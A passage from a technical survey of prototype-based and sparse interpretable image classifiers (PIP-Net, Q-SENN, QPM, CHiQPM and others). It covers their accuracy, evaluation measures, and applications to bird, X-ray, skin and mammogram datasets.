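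With ConvNeXt, the final layer has 153,600 class weights for CUB (768 channels times 200 species), and 99.3% of them are zero. That leaves about 1,100 weights, or five to six per species. PIP-Net allows classes to share attributes, but these weights are spread over 495 prototypes, so an average prototype is used for only about two species. In Comprehensible CNN, each phrase was on the lists of about ten.

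The PartImageNet results are a better indication of how much accuracy the design loses, because Nauta and colleagues compared PIP-Net with an ordinary network of the same type. The dataset covers 158 ImageNet classes, which differ much more than bird species do. PIP-Net classified 85% of the photographs correctly with 262 prototypes, compared with 91% for the ordinary ConvNeXt, although Nauta and colleagues did not tune PIP-Net further for this dataset.

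The PIP-Net paper tested abstention with a network trained on 37 breeds of cats and dogs. Each class had a score threshold, set so that 95% of pet photographs passed. Only 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs passed. With a network trained on the bird photographs in CUB, 1.1% of cars and 8.1% of pets passed. The pet network also gave low but nonzero scores to a water buffalo, which looks a little like a black dog. Cars and pets are easy for a bird classifier to reject, but an unfamiliar bird species would probably collect points for several known species, because it has a beak, wings and often familiar markings.

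### Purity, colours and counting

Nauta and colleagues also measured whether each prototype consistently responds to the same body part. For each prototype with a nonzero class weight, they took the ten photographs with the highest presence scores and cut from each the 32-by-32-pixel patch where the prototype responded most. They checked which of CUB's marked parts lay inside each patch, without distinguishing left from right. A prototype's purity is the share of its ten patches that contain the most frequent part. For example, if that part is the beak and eight patches contain it, the purity is 0.8.

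On the test photographs, PIP-Net with ConvNeXt averaged a purity of 0.93, compared with 0.46 for ProtoPNet. But ProtoPNet used a ResNet backbone, and PIP-Net with ResNet-50 reached 0.65, so about half or more of the advantage depends on the backbone. Nauta and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt helps because it splits the image into patches in its first layer and has fewer output channels.

The class labels also raised purity a great deal. After the first training phase, it was 0.60 with ConvNeXt and 0.29 with ResNet-50. This is a little surprising, because Nauta and colleagues blame the mixed prototypes of earlier models on reliance on class labels. Apparently labels help when the prototypes already respond to similar-looking patches and the alignment loss is still applied.

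Like homogeneity and singleness, purity depends only on where a prototype responds, so it doesn't measure whether the prototype responds to a consistent colour. A prototype that responds to heads of every colour has a perfect purity of 1. A prototype for anything bright blue might respond to four wings, three heads and three tails, which would give it a purity of about 0.4, even though a person could easily name it. Nauta and colleagues found such colour prototypes, as well as ones for human skin and tree leaves, and suggest that they account for some of the low values. The hue changes in training should make prototypes somewhat less sensitive to colour, but evidently some sensitivity remains.

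*LucidPPN* (2024) addresses this gap by separating colour from shape and texture. One branch of the network receives the photograph in greyscale, so it cannot use colour. The other receives a colour version shrunk to the size of the feature maps, which keeps the colours but hardly any detail. An explanation can then show whether a part matched because of its shape or its colour.

High purity in the top ten photographs is also weak evidence about the rest. Schlinge and colleagues measured part consistency over a whole test set and found it generally low for all three models, with PIP-Net slightly ahead. Nauta and colleagues measured purity on PartImageNet over every patch where a prototype's presence exceeded 0.5, and it was still 92%. The two results are hard to compare because the datasets, backbones and definitions differ.

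PIP-Net also cannot count occurrences of a prototype, because max pooling keeps only its highest response. A prototype for a white wing bar gets a presence score of 0.9 whether it responds with 0.9 at one position or at two. Two species that differ only in the number of wing bars would therefore get the same score from this prototype. The network could learn another prototype for two bars close together, but it has no general way to add up occurrences. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that PIP-Net may be unsuitable for datasets in which classes differ only in the number of occurrences.

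### Splitting mixed prototypes

Some prototypes in PIP-Net still combine unrelated things, such as a bird's head and its wing. People can switch a prototype off, as *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023) showed, but this also removes the useful part of its evidence. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) developed YoursProtoP, which lets a user split a mixed prototype in two.

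YoursProtoP first looks for prototypes to split. It compares the backbone's outputs for a prototype's strongest patches and searches for groups that are similar within themselves but different from each other. A user then sorts a candidate's patches into "Concept A", "Concept B" and "Something Else". YoursProtoP copies the prototype's filter and class weights, then retrains only the original and copied filters. One learns to respond to A and the other to B, and both learn to respond weakly to patches that belong to other prototypes. Because the two share a softmax, a higher response from one lowers the other. Finally, YoursProtoP resets the two prototypes' class weights and briefly retrains them.

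Unlike the sub-units in DUNE, each half has its own class weights, so a class can use the head without the wing.

On CUB, splitting the ten most mixed prototypes raised their average purity from 0.84 to 0.90, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The 0.90 covers only those ten prototypes, so it is not directly comparable to the 0.93 that Nauta and colleagues reported for a whole model. Michalski and colleagues ran a study with 54 people, 18 each for birds, cars and pets. The bird group agreed that 91.7% of the selected prototypes were inconsistent and judged 88.3% of the split ones to be more consistent than before. These judgements may be generous, because participants were rating the results of their own sorting. The task took six to ten minutes on average.

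Participants agreed with each other on only 50% of the labels for pet prototypes, compared with 89% for birds, possibly because some of the pet prototypes mixed more than two things. YoursProtoP makes only two-way splits. A user could repeat the procedure, but this may reduce accuracy, which fell on a synthetic bird dataset as the number of splits grew.

### Prototypes that repeat each other

A set of pure prototypes can still describe a bird poorly if most of them respond to the same part. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a class for which six of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes respond to nearly identical wing patterns. PIP-Net's softmax makes such repetition harder, because two prototypes cannot both respond fully at the same position. But its tanh loss requires only that each prototype occurs somewhere, so two prototypes could still divide similar wings between them.

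Lin and Wright changed ProtoPNet instead. They added a layer with ten attention heads, parallel units that each combine information from across the image differently. The model compares each of a class's ten prototypes with the output of just one head, and an extra loss pushes the prototypes of different heads apart. Another loss penalises responses to the background, so training needs an outline of the bird in every photograph.

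They introduced two measures based on CUB's part annotations. Coverage is high when most prototypes match some part and most parts have a matching prototype. Diversity is high when prototypes on the same part overlap little and the parts have similar numbers of prototypes. Compared with ProtoPNet on the same backbone, the full method raised coverage from 0.443 to 0.596, diversity from 0.152 to 0.427 and accuracy from 76.1% to 81.7%. Separate runs suggest that the background penalty should not be too strict. Accuracy was highest, at 82.0%, when the loss tolerated up to a quarter of a prototype's activity outside the bird.

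The method makes the evidence for each species more varied, but it keeps ProtoPNet's 2,000 class-specific prototypes, so species still don't share evidence. Coverage and diversity, like purity, do not account for colour.

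## Models that describe each class with about five features

PIP-Net's explanation of a single prediction is short, but a person who wants to check the whole bird classifier still has to look through its 495 prototypes. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) set out to shorten both the explanation and the full list. Their SLDD-Model (for "sparse low-dimensional decision") describes each class with about five filters, which they call features, from a shared pool of 50. With five filters for each of 200 species, an average filter is used for 20 species, so it can't simply detect one of them. A pool of 50 is still large enough to tell the species apart, because there are about 2.1 million ways to choose five filters from it.

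### The SLDD-Model

Five filters make a poor description if they all respond to the bird's head. Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore train an ordinary network with an additional feature diversity loss, which pushes filters towards different regions of the image. For each filter d, a softmax turns the feature map m_d into shares that add up to 1 over all positions (i, j). The loss scales these shares by the filter's pooled response p_d and its weight for the predicted class k:

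ŝ_d(i, j) = softmax_ij(m_d) · (p_d / max p) · |w_dk| / ‖w_k‖

L_div = −Σ_ij max_d ŝ_d(i, j)

Here max p is the largest pooled response and ‖w_k‖ is the Euclidean length of the class's weight vector. The loss counts only the highest value across the filters at each position. If two filters have equal responses and weights, and each map has one sharp peak, each peak has a value of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The loss is then −0.71 if the peaks coincide and −1.41 if they are apart. This rewards filters for responding in different places rather than for detecting different attributes, so a filter for the beak's shape and one for its colour would give a higher loss if they peaked at the same spot.

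Norrenbrock and colleagues next reduce the network's 2,048 filters to 50 using glm-saga, an algorithm that fits a linear layer while penalizing its weights. A strong penalty keeps every weight at zero, and as the algorithm relaxes it, the most useful weights become nonzero. They run the algorithm until a new filter receives a nonzero weight, keep that filter, and repeat until they have 50. They then fit a layer to these 50 filters and choose a solution with at most five nonzero weights per class on average. Finally, they freeze this layer and continue training the backbone so that the filters adapt to the classes that use them.

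Further training of the backbone matters most on large datasets. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. With the sparse layer on 50 filters, accuracy dropped to 44.8%, and further training raised it to 72.8%. On CUB, the corresponding figures were 86.6%, 81.7% and 84.0%. When the five filters for each class could come from all 2,048, accuracy was 76.7% on ImageNet and 86.5% on CUB, but many of those filters were used for only one class.

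Norrenbrock and colleagues measured diversity by comparing the maps of the five filters with the largest weights for the predicted class. The score is 20% if all five respond in the same place and 100% if they don't overlap. On CUB, the diversity loss raised the score from 46.5% to 72.6%, which is unsurprising because the loss and the score have nearly the same formula. Accuracy also rose, from 83.4% to 84.0%.

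### Q-SENN: plus, minus or nothing

The SLDD-Model's class weights can take any value, so a filter used for 20 species can still mainly help identify one. Suppose a filter has a weight of 2.0 for one species and 0.5 for another. A response of 1 puts the first species' score ahead by 1.5, and a response of 3 puts it ahead by 4.5. Training can then improve accuracy by making the filter respond more strongly to the first species. If both weights are equal, a stronger response raises both scores equally, which removes this incentive.

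In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) therefore restrict each weight to α, 0 or −α. For CUB, they keep the 1,000 weights with the largest absolute values, an average of five per species, and set the rest to zero. They then replace each kept weight with α or −α, where α is the average absolute value of the kept weights.

They also train briefly with the layer frozen, then fit and quantise a new layer for the changed filters, and they do this four times in all. The idea is that filters become more general when many classes share them, so a weight that relied on a coincidence, such as a typical background, is no longer useful and drops out of the next layer.

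The evidence mostly supports this reasoning. Ignoring signs, the largest contribution averaged 47% of the total for the predicted class in the SLDD-Model and 30% in Q-SENN. Norrenbrock and colleagues also repeated Koh and colleagues' test with shuffled backgrounds. Q-SENN reached 67.3% accuracy, the SLDD-Model 64.1% and an ordinary ResNet-50 39.4%. Q-SENN's accuracy fell to 63.9% without the repeated fitting but rose to 70.0% without quantisation, so restricting the weights to three values reduced accuracy on this test.

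### QPM: choosing filters and classes together

Glm-saga selects filters one at a time, and an early choice may turn out badly once the others are in place. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, instead choose the 50 filters and their assignment to classes in a single optimisation problem. QPM stands for Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model. Let s_d be 1 if the model keeps filter d and 0 otherwise, and let w_dk be 1 if class k uses it and 0 otherwise. The method maximises

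Z = Σ_k Σ_d a_dk · w_dk · s_d − Σ_d Σ_e r_de · s_d · s_e + Σ_d b_d · s_d

under three constraints:

- Σ_d s_d = 50, so the model keeps 50 filters.
- Σ_d w_dk · s_d = 5 for every class k, so each class uses exactly five.
- Σ_d w_dk · w_dj · s_d < 5 for every pair of classes k and j, so no two classes use the same five.

The first sum in Z rewards assigning filter d to class k when a_dk, the correlation over the training photographs between the filter's response and membership in the class, is high. The second sum penalises redundancy, because r_de is high when filters d and e correlate with the same classes. The last sum favours filters whose responses are concentrated in a small area. On CUB, dropping the redundancy penalty lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 84.4%, while dropping the preference for small areas made almost no difference.

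The full problem is too large to solve exactly, so Norrenbrock and colleagues solve a relaxed version and add constraints where the solution violates them. This usually takes less than four hours for CUB and about 11 for ImageNet. When they spent three days on the full problem for CUB, Z improved by 0.5% but accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. A better solution therefore seems to help little, probably because a, r and b only approximate what makes a good filter. As before, the backbone then trains further with the assignment fixed.

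### CHiQPM: similar classes and sets of classes

Two QPM classes are easiest to compare when they share four of their five filters, but few pairs do. Norrenbrock and colleagues address this in CHiQPM, the Calibrated Hierarchical QPM. They find the pairs of classes that the original network treats as most similar (100 pairs for CUB) and require the solution to contain at least that many pairs that share four filters. On ImageNet, enough such pairs arise without the requirement.

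Similar pairs create a problem in training. If two species share four filters, raising those four responses helps both equally, so the classification loss acts almost entirely on the fifth. In one example, its effect on the fifth filter was about 4,000 times as strong as on the shared ones. A filter for a red eye would then be under pressure to respond to anything else that is typical of the red-eyed species. CHiQPM counters this with a feature grounding loss:

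L_feat = −(mean response of the class's five filters − mean response of the other 45) / largest response

It acts on all five filters equally and discourages responses from the rest. On CUB, it reduced the share of nonzero responses from 39.9% to 22.3% without lowering accuracy.

The hierarchy in CHiQPM is different for every photograph. The model ranks the predicted class's five filters by response. At level 1, it predicts every class whose strongest filter is the same one. At level 2, the two strongest filters must match in the same order, and so on down to level 5, where only the predicted class remains. On CUB, the sets had these sizes:

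| Matching filters | Average number of classes | Sets containing the right class |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 85.3% |
| 4 | 1.45 | 89.5% |
| 3 | 2.12 | 91.6% |
| 2 | 4.43 | 93.8% |
| 1 | 20.17 | 96.5% |

For example, Norrenbrock and colleagues show an image of a bronzed cowbird whose pale red eye is hard to see. The filters that its class shares with other black birds respond clearly, but the red-eye filter hardly responds, so the model predicts a set of black bird species that includes the bronzed cowbird.

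Calibration determines how far up the hierarchy CHiQPM goes. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold on held-out photographs so that the predicted sets contain the right class at a chosen rate. The guarantee holds on average, so the rate can be lower for a particular species. At a rate of 88% on CUB, CHiQPM's sets averaged 1.22 classes, close to the 1.16 of a standard conformal method that ignores the hierarchy. CHiQPM's sets are easier to explain, but they become much larger at high rates, averaging 9.05 classes at 95%, compared with 2.41 for the standard method.

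### One bird under three kinds of weights

The bronzed cowbird can also show what each kind of class weight allows a reader to say. The attribute names and numbers here are invented, apart from the red eye, which Norrenbrock and colleagues identified in QPM:

| Class weights | Description of the bronzed cowbird |
|---|---|
| Signed (SLDD-Model) | 1.6 · red eye + 0.9 · black neck + 0.4 · dark wing − 0.2 · long tail − 1.1 · yellow belly − 0.3 |
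| Quantised (Q-SENN) | 0.8 · (red eye + black neck + dark wing − long tail − yellow belly) − 0.3 |
| Positive (QPM, CHiQPM) | red eye + black neck + dark wing + short tail + thick beak |

The signed description shows that a red eye counts four times as much as a dark wing, but such a description may consist mostly of what the class is not. On ImageNet, the SLDD-Model repeatedly described a class with one positive weight and one very large negative weight.

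The quantised description lists only which filters count for the bird and which count against it. This makes it easier to remember, but descriptions of different classes are still hard to compare because each class has its own constant and its own number of filters. Five is only the average in Q-SENN and the SLDD-Model, so one class may have two filters and another ten.

In the positive description, every class has five filters with equal weight and no constant. If the bronzed cowbird and the shiny cowbird differ only in that the first has a red-eye filter and the second has a glossy-back filter, the four shared filters cancel, and the bronzed cowbird scores higher than the shiny cowbird exactly when the red-eye filter responds more strongly than the glossy-back filter. Neither of the other formats guarantees such a simple comparison.

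However, such a description cannot define a class by something it lacks, a limitation that Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge. As with PIP-Net, replacing one negative weight could require positive weights for nearly all the other classes, and QPM allows each class only five.

In QPM, an absent attribute lowers the score of a class whose description includes it, even though the attribute's weight is 1. This happens because, before the final training, the method subtracts each filter's average response and divides by its standard deviation. If a filter has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, a response of zero becomes −0.5. CHiQPM sets these negative values to zero, so its class scores are sums of supporting evidence only.

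### Accuracy, diversity and alignment

The table compares the four models with an ordinary ResNet-50. Except for the accuracy on ImageNet, all values are for CUB.

| Model | Accuracy, CUB | Accuracy, ImageNet | Spatial diversity | Class-independence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 86.6% | 76.1% | 57.7% | 98.0% | 1.0 |
| SLDD-Model | 84.5% | 72.7% | 88.2% | 96.2% | 1.9 |
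| Q-SENN | 84.7% | 74.3% | 93.3% | 95.5% | 2.2 |
| QPM | 85.1% | 74.2% | 90.1% | 97.0% | 1.9 |
| CHiQPM | 85.3% | 75.3% | 88.1% | 94.1% | 3.8 |

By 2025, the limit of five filters per class reduced accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points on CUB and 0.8 on ImageNet. The spatial diversity score revises the earlier one so that it no longer depends on the scale of the feature maps. All four models score well on birds. On ImageNet, however, CHiQPM scored only 42.9%, compared with 64.1% for QPM and 82.0% for Q-SENN. With a much larger weight on the diversity loss, CHiQPM reached 77.0%, and its accuracy hardly changed.

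Class-independence measures how general a model's filters are. It equals 1 minus the average share of a filter's total activity that comes from the class that activates it most. A filter that responds equally to 20 species and to no others would score 95%, so the four models score about what they should. PIP-Net scored 75.6%. But the ordinary network scores highest, because a filter that responds a little to everything also counts as general.

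Alignment compares filters with the 312 annotated attributes in CUB. For each filter and attribute, it takes the difference between the filter's average response with and without the attribute and divides it by the filter's overall average response. The highest value is the filter's score, and the table shows the mean score over filters. The figures for the first three models come from experiments with larger images, so they are not strictly comparable with those for the last two.

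Alignment cannot distinguish a filter that detects an attribute from one that detects a single class with that attribute. Suppose 10% of photographs show a red eye. A perfect red-eye filter, which responds with 1 to these photographs and 0 to all others, scores 1 / 0.1 = 10. A filter that detects only one red-eyed species, which makes up 0.5% of the photographs, has an average response of 0.05 where there is a red eye and 0.005 overall, so it also scores 10. This may explain why Q-SENN without quantisation had a higher alignment (3.1 instead of 2.2) although its predictions depended more on a single filter.

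Filters that are often exactly zero also score higher on this measure. CHiQPM's alignment was 3.0 without the grounding loss, and 1.9 when the step that removes negative values was also left out. More than half of its advantage over QPM therefore comes with this step, which lowers the average response in the measure's denominator, so the filters may not have become much better at detecting attributes.

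*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) applied QPM to a newer backbone, a frozen DINOv2, and added a small trainable network between the backbone and the filters. The model classified 88.3% of uncropped CUB photographs correctly, compared with 87.9% for an ordinary linear layer on DINOv2. The linear layer did not have the extra network, and the paper notes that it performed below DINOv2's published results, so the comparison probably overstates the model's advantage. The paper also attributes the lower accuracy of a larger DINOv2 (86.5%) to patches that contain too little information about the rest of the image. In this model, too, a response at the beak may therefore also reflect other parts of the image.

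### Why five, and five of what?

Norrenbrock and colleagues justify the number five with George Miller's 1956 article on the "magical number seven, plus or minus two". They take it to mean that people can consider between five and nine things at once, so five should suit everyone. The argument is loose because Miller was largely concerned with how many digits or words people can repeat after hearing them once, whereas the reader of an explanation has the list on the page. Miller's items were also familiar units, unlike a heat map without a name.

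Accuracy is a better reason to use about five features. In the SLDD-Model, accuracy fell only when classes had fewer than five filters. *MonoQPM* (2026), which builds on QPM, repeats the argument from Miller but adds that more than five filters bring no significant gain on the datasets used to test QPM. The exact number depends on the backbone. Zimmermann and colleagues reached the same 88.3% with four filters per class from a pool of 40.

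Training does not assign names to the filters in any of these models. A reader sees five heat maps, which show where the filters respond but not what they respond to. For example, QPM's descriptions of the Rottweiler and the Doberman share four filters, and each breed has its own filter for the head. The reader can tell that the model separates the breeds by their heads, but not whether it uses the ears, the muzzle or the colour.

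The short list is still somewhat useful without names. It suggests that the model will confuse the two breeds when the head is hidden, and Norrenbrock and colleagues show a Doberman with its head out of view that QPM classified as a Rottweiler. They selected this example, but few networks with 2,048 filters per class would let a person make such a prediction. A pool of 50 filters is also small enough for a person to inspect and name each one.

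Filters are hard to name because the same filter can detect different things in different classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues used CUB's annotations to examine QPM's red-eye filter. Between the two cowbird species, a red eye raised the response by almost four times the filter's average. Across all species, the filter was largely insensitive to red eyes, because it also detected other things in birds that look less like cowbirds. "Red eye" is therefore a good name for the filter in the cowbird's description, but possibly a wrong one in other descriptions that use it. The problem is probably worse on ImageNet, where each filter is used for about 100 classes.

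It is still unknown whether five unnamed filters help people understand or predict a model's decisions. Norrenbrock and colleagues wrote in the Q-SENN paper that only experiments with people could measure this, and two years later they listed such studies for CHiQPM as future work.

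## PIP-Net on X-rays and skin images

Medical images allow a stricter test of such explanations, because doctors know what many diseases look like. Three claims need separate evidence: that a model is accurate, that its attributes match medical signs, and that clinicians make better decisions with it. A model can be accurate even if its attributes don't match medical signs, for example if it recognises hospital equipment instead of the injury.

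Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues examined the first two claims in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023). They trained PIP-Net, whose prototypes can only add evidence to a class score, on four datasets. The public ISIC dataset contains photographs of malignant and benign skin lesions, and the public MURA dataset contains normal and abnormal X-rays of bones from the shoulder to the fingers. The HIP and ANKLE datasets contain X-rays with and without fractures from a Dutch hospital. Each training image had one label and no marks showing where any abnormality was.

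| Dataset | Training images | Test images | Accuracy | Abnormal images correct | Normal images correct | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | 19,190 | 3,097 | 94.1% | 67.0% | 97.7% | 119 | 13.8 |
| MURA | 36,808 | 3,197 | 82.1% | 72.0% | 91.3% | 75 | 7.6 |
| HIP | 7,548 | 1,864 | 94.0% | 94.9% | 93.2% | 99 | 7.4 |
| ANKLE | 20,835 | 5,202 | 77.3% | 76.9% | 77.8% | 29 | 2.5 |

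PIP-Net reached 94.1% accuracy on skin lesions, but a program that called every lesion benign would reach 88%, because most of the test images show benign lesions. PIP-Net missed a third of the malignant ones.

Nauta and colleagues compare PIP-Net with an ordinary network only on ISIC, using results from an earlier study. They describe the performance as comparable, but the ordinary network found more malignant lesions than PIP-Net and produced more false alarms. It classified 90% of one class and 75% of the other correctly, and both differences hold whichever figure is for malignant lesions. The X-ray labels contain some noise because every X-ray in an examination received the label of the whole examination, even if the fracture was visible from only one angle.

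### Comparison with medical standards

A trauma surgeon from the hospital helped Nauta and colleagues compare the HIP and ANKLE prototypes with the medical literature. For ankles, they used the Weber standard, which sorts fractures of the fibula (the thinner bone of the lower leg) into types A, B and C by height. The most frequent prototype responded to type B fractures, the most common type, and more weakly to type C. Another responded at the lower end of the bony bump on the inside of the ankle, where fractures are also common. An important prototype for "no fracture" responded at the joint where type B fractures usually end. The labels did not distinguish fracture types, so PIP-Net learned these differences from the images.

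The hip prototypes were harder to interpret. The most important one for fractures responded where the thigh bone meets its socket, although the fracture was often slightly lower. It may have detected signs of arthritis and bone loss, which are more common in older people and so make a fracture more likely. The second responded at a small bump near the top of the thigh bone. The fracture was there in some images but higher up in others.

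This is encouraging evidence for the second claim, especially for ankles, but it comes from selected prototypes. The surgeon did not rate all the prototypes, so the share that matches medical signs is unknown. A few ankle prototypes with lower weights responded to soft tissue that seemed medically irrelevant.

### Text, casts and wrong labels

PIP-Net's first training phase uses no class labels, so the model can learn prototypes for anything that recurs in the images, including things useless for diagnosis. People can check the data by looking through these prototypes. In the HIP dataset, one prototype showed that a few X-rays had text in the upper-right corner. Such a check could help a hospital find personal details it failed to remove.

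A classifier can use text in an image as a shortcut. In MURA, one of the ten most important prototypes for "normal" responded to rotated text. In ANKLE, a prototype for "fracture" responded to casts and splints. The X-rays showing them came from follow-up visits and should not have been in the dataset. A network can score well on these X-rays by recognising casts, without finding any fractures.

Prototypes can also expose labelling errors. Most of the important prototypes for "abnormal" in MURA responded to metal, such as screws, plates and artificial shoulders. This is correct because MURA counts metal as an abnormality, but it is little help in finding a new injury. One prototype for metal in the hand responded to an X-ray labelled "normal", so the label was wrong. Nauta and colleagues give this as an example but do not measure how many errors a person could find this way.

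### Disabling a prototype

To disable prototype d, a person sets its weight w_dk to zero for every class k. This removes its contribution p_d · w_dk from each class score and leaves all other contributions the same, because the backbone and the presence scores do not change.

Nauta and colleagues tested this on a known shortcut in ISIC. About half of the benign photographs contain a coloured calibration patch, and none of the malignant ones do. The researchers used existing outlines of the patches to find 43 prototypes that often responded to patches, then disabled all 43. For one photograph of a malignant lesion with a patch pasted in, this reduced the benign score from 271.7 to 0.2 and left the malignant score at 48.1, which corrected the prediction.

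| ISIC test images | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Malignant | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with a patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign, with a patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Benign, without a patch | 95.6% | 93.8% |

Before the correction, pasting in a patch made PIP-Net miss nine out of ten malignant lesions, but afterwards it made little difference. Overall accuracy fell slightly, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would have chosen the faulty model. The corrected model still missed almost a third of malignant lesions, because disabling prototypes removes misleading evidence but cannot add evidence the model failed to learn.

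ISIC is a better test of correcting a shortcut than of discovering one, since Nauta and colleagues chose the dataset because of its patches. In HIP, they found a shortcut by looking at the prototypes. Of the 42 prototypes for "fracture", 20 responded only to a view that the emergency room takes of patients who cannot move. Such patients often have a broken hip, so the view predicts a fracture.

When Nauta and colleagues disabled these prototypes, both class scores fell to zero for about half of the images with this view. PIP-Net then abstains, which is safer than basing a diagnosis on the type of X-ray but leaves many of these patients without a prediction. The paper does not report the accuracy of the corrected hip model.

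### Radiologists rate the prototypes

De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) tested the second claim more systematically in *PIPNet3D*. They adapted PIP-Net to three-dimensional brain scans and trained it to distinguish 243 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from 307 scans of healthy people. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) was 82%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network with the same backbone. The difference was not statistically significant.

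Two radiologists rated all 35 prototypes from five training runs. They judged 90% to show a pattern that fitted the diagnosis and 70% to lie in a brain region that Alzheimer's typically affects. They placed 87% of the prototypes that supported Alzheimer's in such a region, but only 54% of those that supported "healthy". One "healthy" prototype showed enlarged fluid-filled spaces in the brain, which are a sign of Alzheimer's.

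De Santi and colleagues suggest that the healthy class did worse because PIP-Net has to find evidence for every class, even one defined by the absence of disease. The imaginary cat without stripes had the same problem. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similar gap for ProtoPNet: a radiologist accepted about 88% of its prototypes for malignant breast masses but only 50% of those for benign ones.

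Disabling the prototypes with unsuitable patterns did not significantly change PIPNet3D's accuracy. However, each run had only about 110 test scans, too few to rule out a modest loss. For each prototype, the radiologists also saw only the training scan that activated it most.

### Accurate models that miss the lesion

Results for breast cancer were much less favourable. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2024) compared PIP-Net, ProtoPNet and an extension of ProtoPNet with three ordinary networks on three sets of mammograms. PIP-Net's AUC, the chance that it scores a random malignant image higher than a random benign one, was 3 to 5 percentage points below that of an ordinary ConvNeXt on every dataset. The extended ProtoPNet, however, had the highest AUC of all the models on one dataset.

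Pathak and colleagues checked these prototypes against a dataset with marked lesions instead of having clinicians rate them. They counted a prototype as relevant if at least one of its ten strongest patches contained the centre of a lesion. Even by this lenient rule, only 28% of PIP-Net's prototypes and 36% of ProtoPNet's were relevant. Others responded to normal tissue, the edge of the breast or the black background. The relevant PIP-Net prototypes were also mixed. On average, only 31% of a prototype's strongest patches showed its main type of lesion, either a mass or a calcium deposit. Lesions are small compared with a whole mammogram, which may partly explain why PIP-Net did worse here than on ankles.

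*PiPViT* replaces PIP-Net's convolutional backbone with a vision transformer and trains it on images at several resolutions, so that prototypes can cover a whole lesion. Oghbaie, Araújo and Bogunović tested it on four datasets of retinal scans. Its balanced accuracy averaged 88.8%, compared with 83.5% for PIP-Net, 89.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 91.6% for the best ordinary network, a SWIN transformer.

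They also tested whether prototypes for drusen, fatty deposits under the retina, responded in the right places. They compared the prototypes' locations with 1,132 deposits that earlier researchers had marked in 105 scans, and collected no new ratings from clinicians. Average precision is high when a prototype finds most deposits and marks few healthy areas. PiPViT scored 0.227, ProtoPNet 0.272 and PIP-Net 0.023, yet all three had an AUC of at least 0.99 for telling scans with drusen from normal ones. Another prototype model had a perfect AUC and an average precision of 0.001. In this test, then, a near-perfect AUC was almost no evidence that a prototype covered the drusen.

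PIP-Net scored low even though its prototypes responded to the right regions. They picked out small spots within the deposits, and max pooling does not encourage them to cover the rest. PiPViT had weaknesses too, sometimes giving too much weight to less relevant regions such as the gel that fills the eye.

The same pattern appears in *GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), which retrained PIP-Net to detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays. PIP-Net's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.964, compared with 0.993 for an ordinary ResNet-50. But its strongest response for tuberculosis fell inside a marked lesion only 5% of the time. The coarse feature maps may account for some of these misses, and the rate for GRAPE's own model was only 12%.

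### Diagnosis patch by patch

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) uses no prototypes and instead divides a chest X-ray into 64 square patches, classifies each one separately with the same network and averages the scores. Unlike in PIP-Net, pixels outside a patch cannot affect its score, so the map of scores shows exactly how much each region contributed.

After training on 223,414 X-rays, the model had an average AUC of 0.907 for ten findings, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network with the same backbone. It did worse on pneumonia, where its AUC was 0.815 with the standard patches and 0.906 with patches four times as wide. Detecting pneumonia may therefore require a view of a larger area.

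Radiologists had outlined the ten findings in the test images. The highest point of MedicalPatchNet's map fell inside the outline in 48.5% of cases, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network and 81.4% for a radiologist. When Wienholt and colleagues measured overlap only in cases where the model had correctly found the disease, a variant of Grad-CAM did better than MedicalPatchNet. No clinicians rated the explanations. The maps show only where the evidence is, so a doctor still has to work out what the network detected in a patch.

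Wienholt and colleagues warn against using an explanation's match with medical signs to measure how accurately it reflects the model. If a network recognises fractures by a letter "R" on the X-ray, an accurate explanation highlights the letter and scores zero. A low score can therefore result from a fault in the model rather than in the explanation.

They also trained PIP-Net on the same chest X-rays with its default settings, and it produced meaningful predictions for only two of 14 labels, "no finding" and "support devices". They suspect that PIP-Net's training makes labels compete for each image, even though one X-ray often shows several diseases. Nauta and colleagues' datasets had only two classes, so this problem could not arise.

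### Do clinicians decide better?

None of these studies measured whether doctors make better diagnoses with the model. Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues had two radiologists assess how interpretable ProtoPNet's outputs for breast lesions were in *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* (2025). But doctors can find an explanation clear and still accept a wrong diagnosis. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians saw correct and incorrect diagnoses with several kinds of explanation, though not prototypes. About half trusted the incorrect diagnoses, and heat maps led to the most errors.

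The closest test of the third claim used recordings of brain waves instead of images. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked eight medical professionals who didn't specialize in reading EEGs to classify 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. They were randomly split into two groups, one helped by a model related to ProtoPNet the first time and the other the second time. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and all eight did better with help.

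When participants had help, they saw both the model's prediction and a similar recording that served as a prototype, so they could have improved just by copying the prediction. To measure what the prototypes added, the study would have needed a third condition in which participants saw only the prediction.

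## How a filter's attribute is shown in image patches

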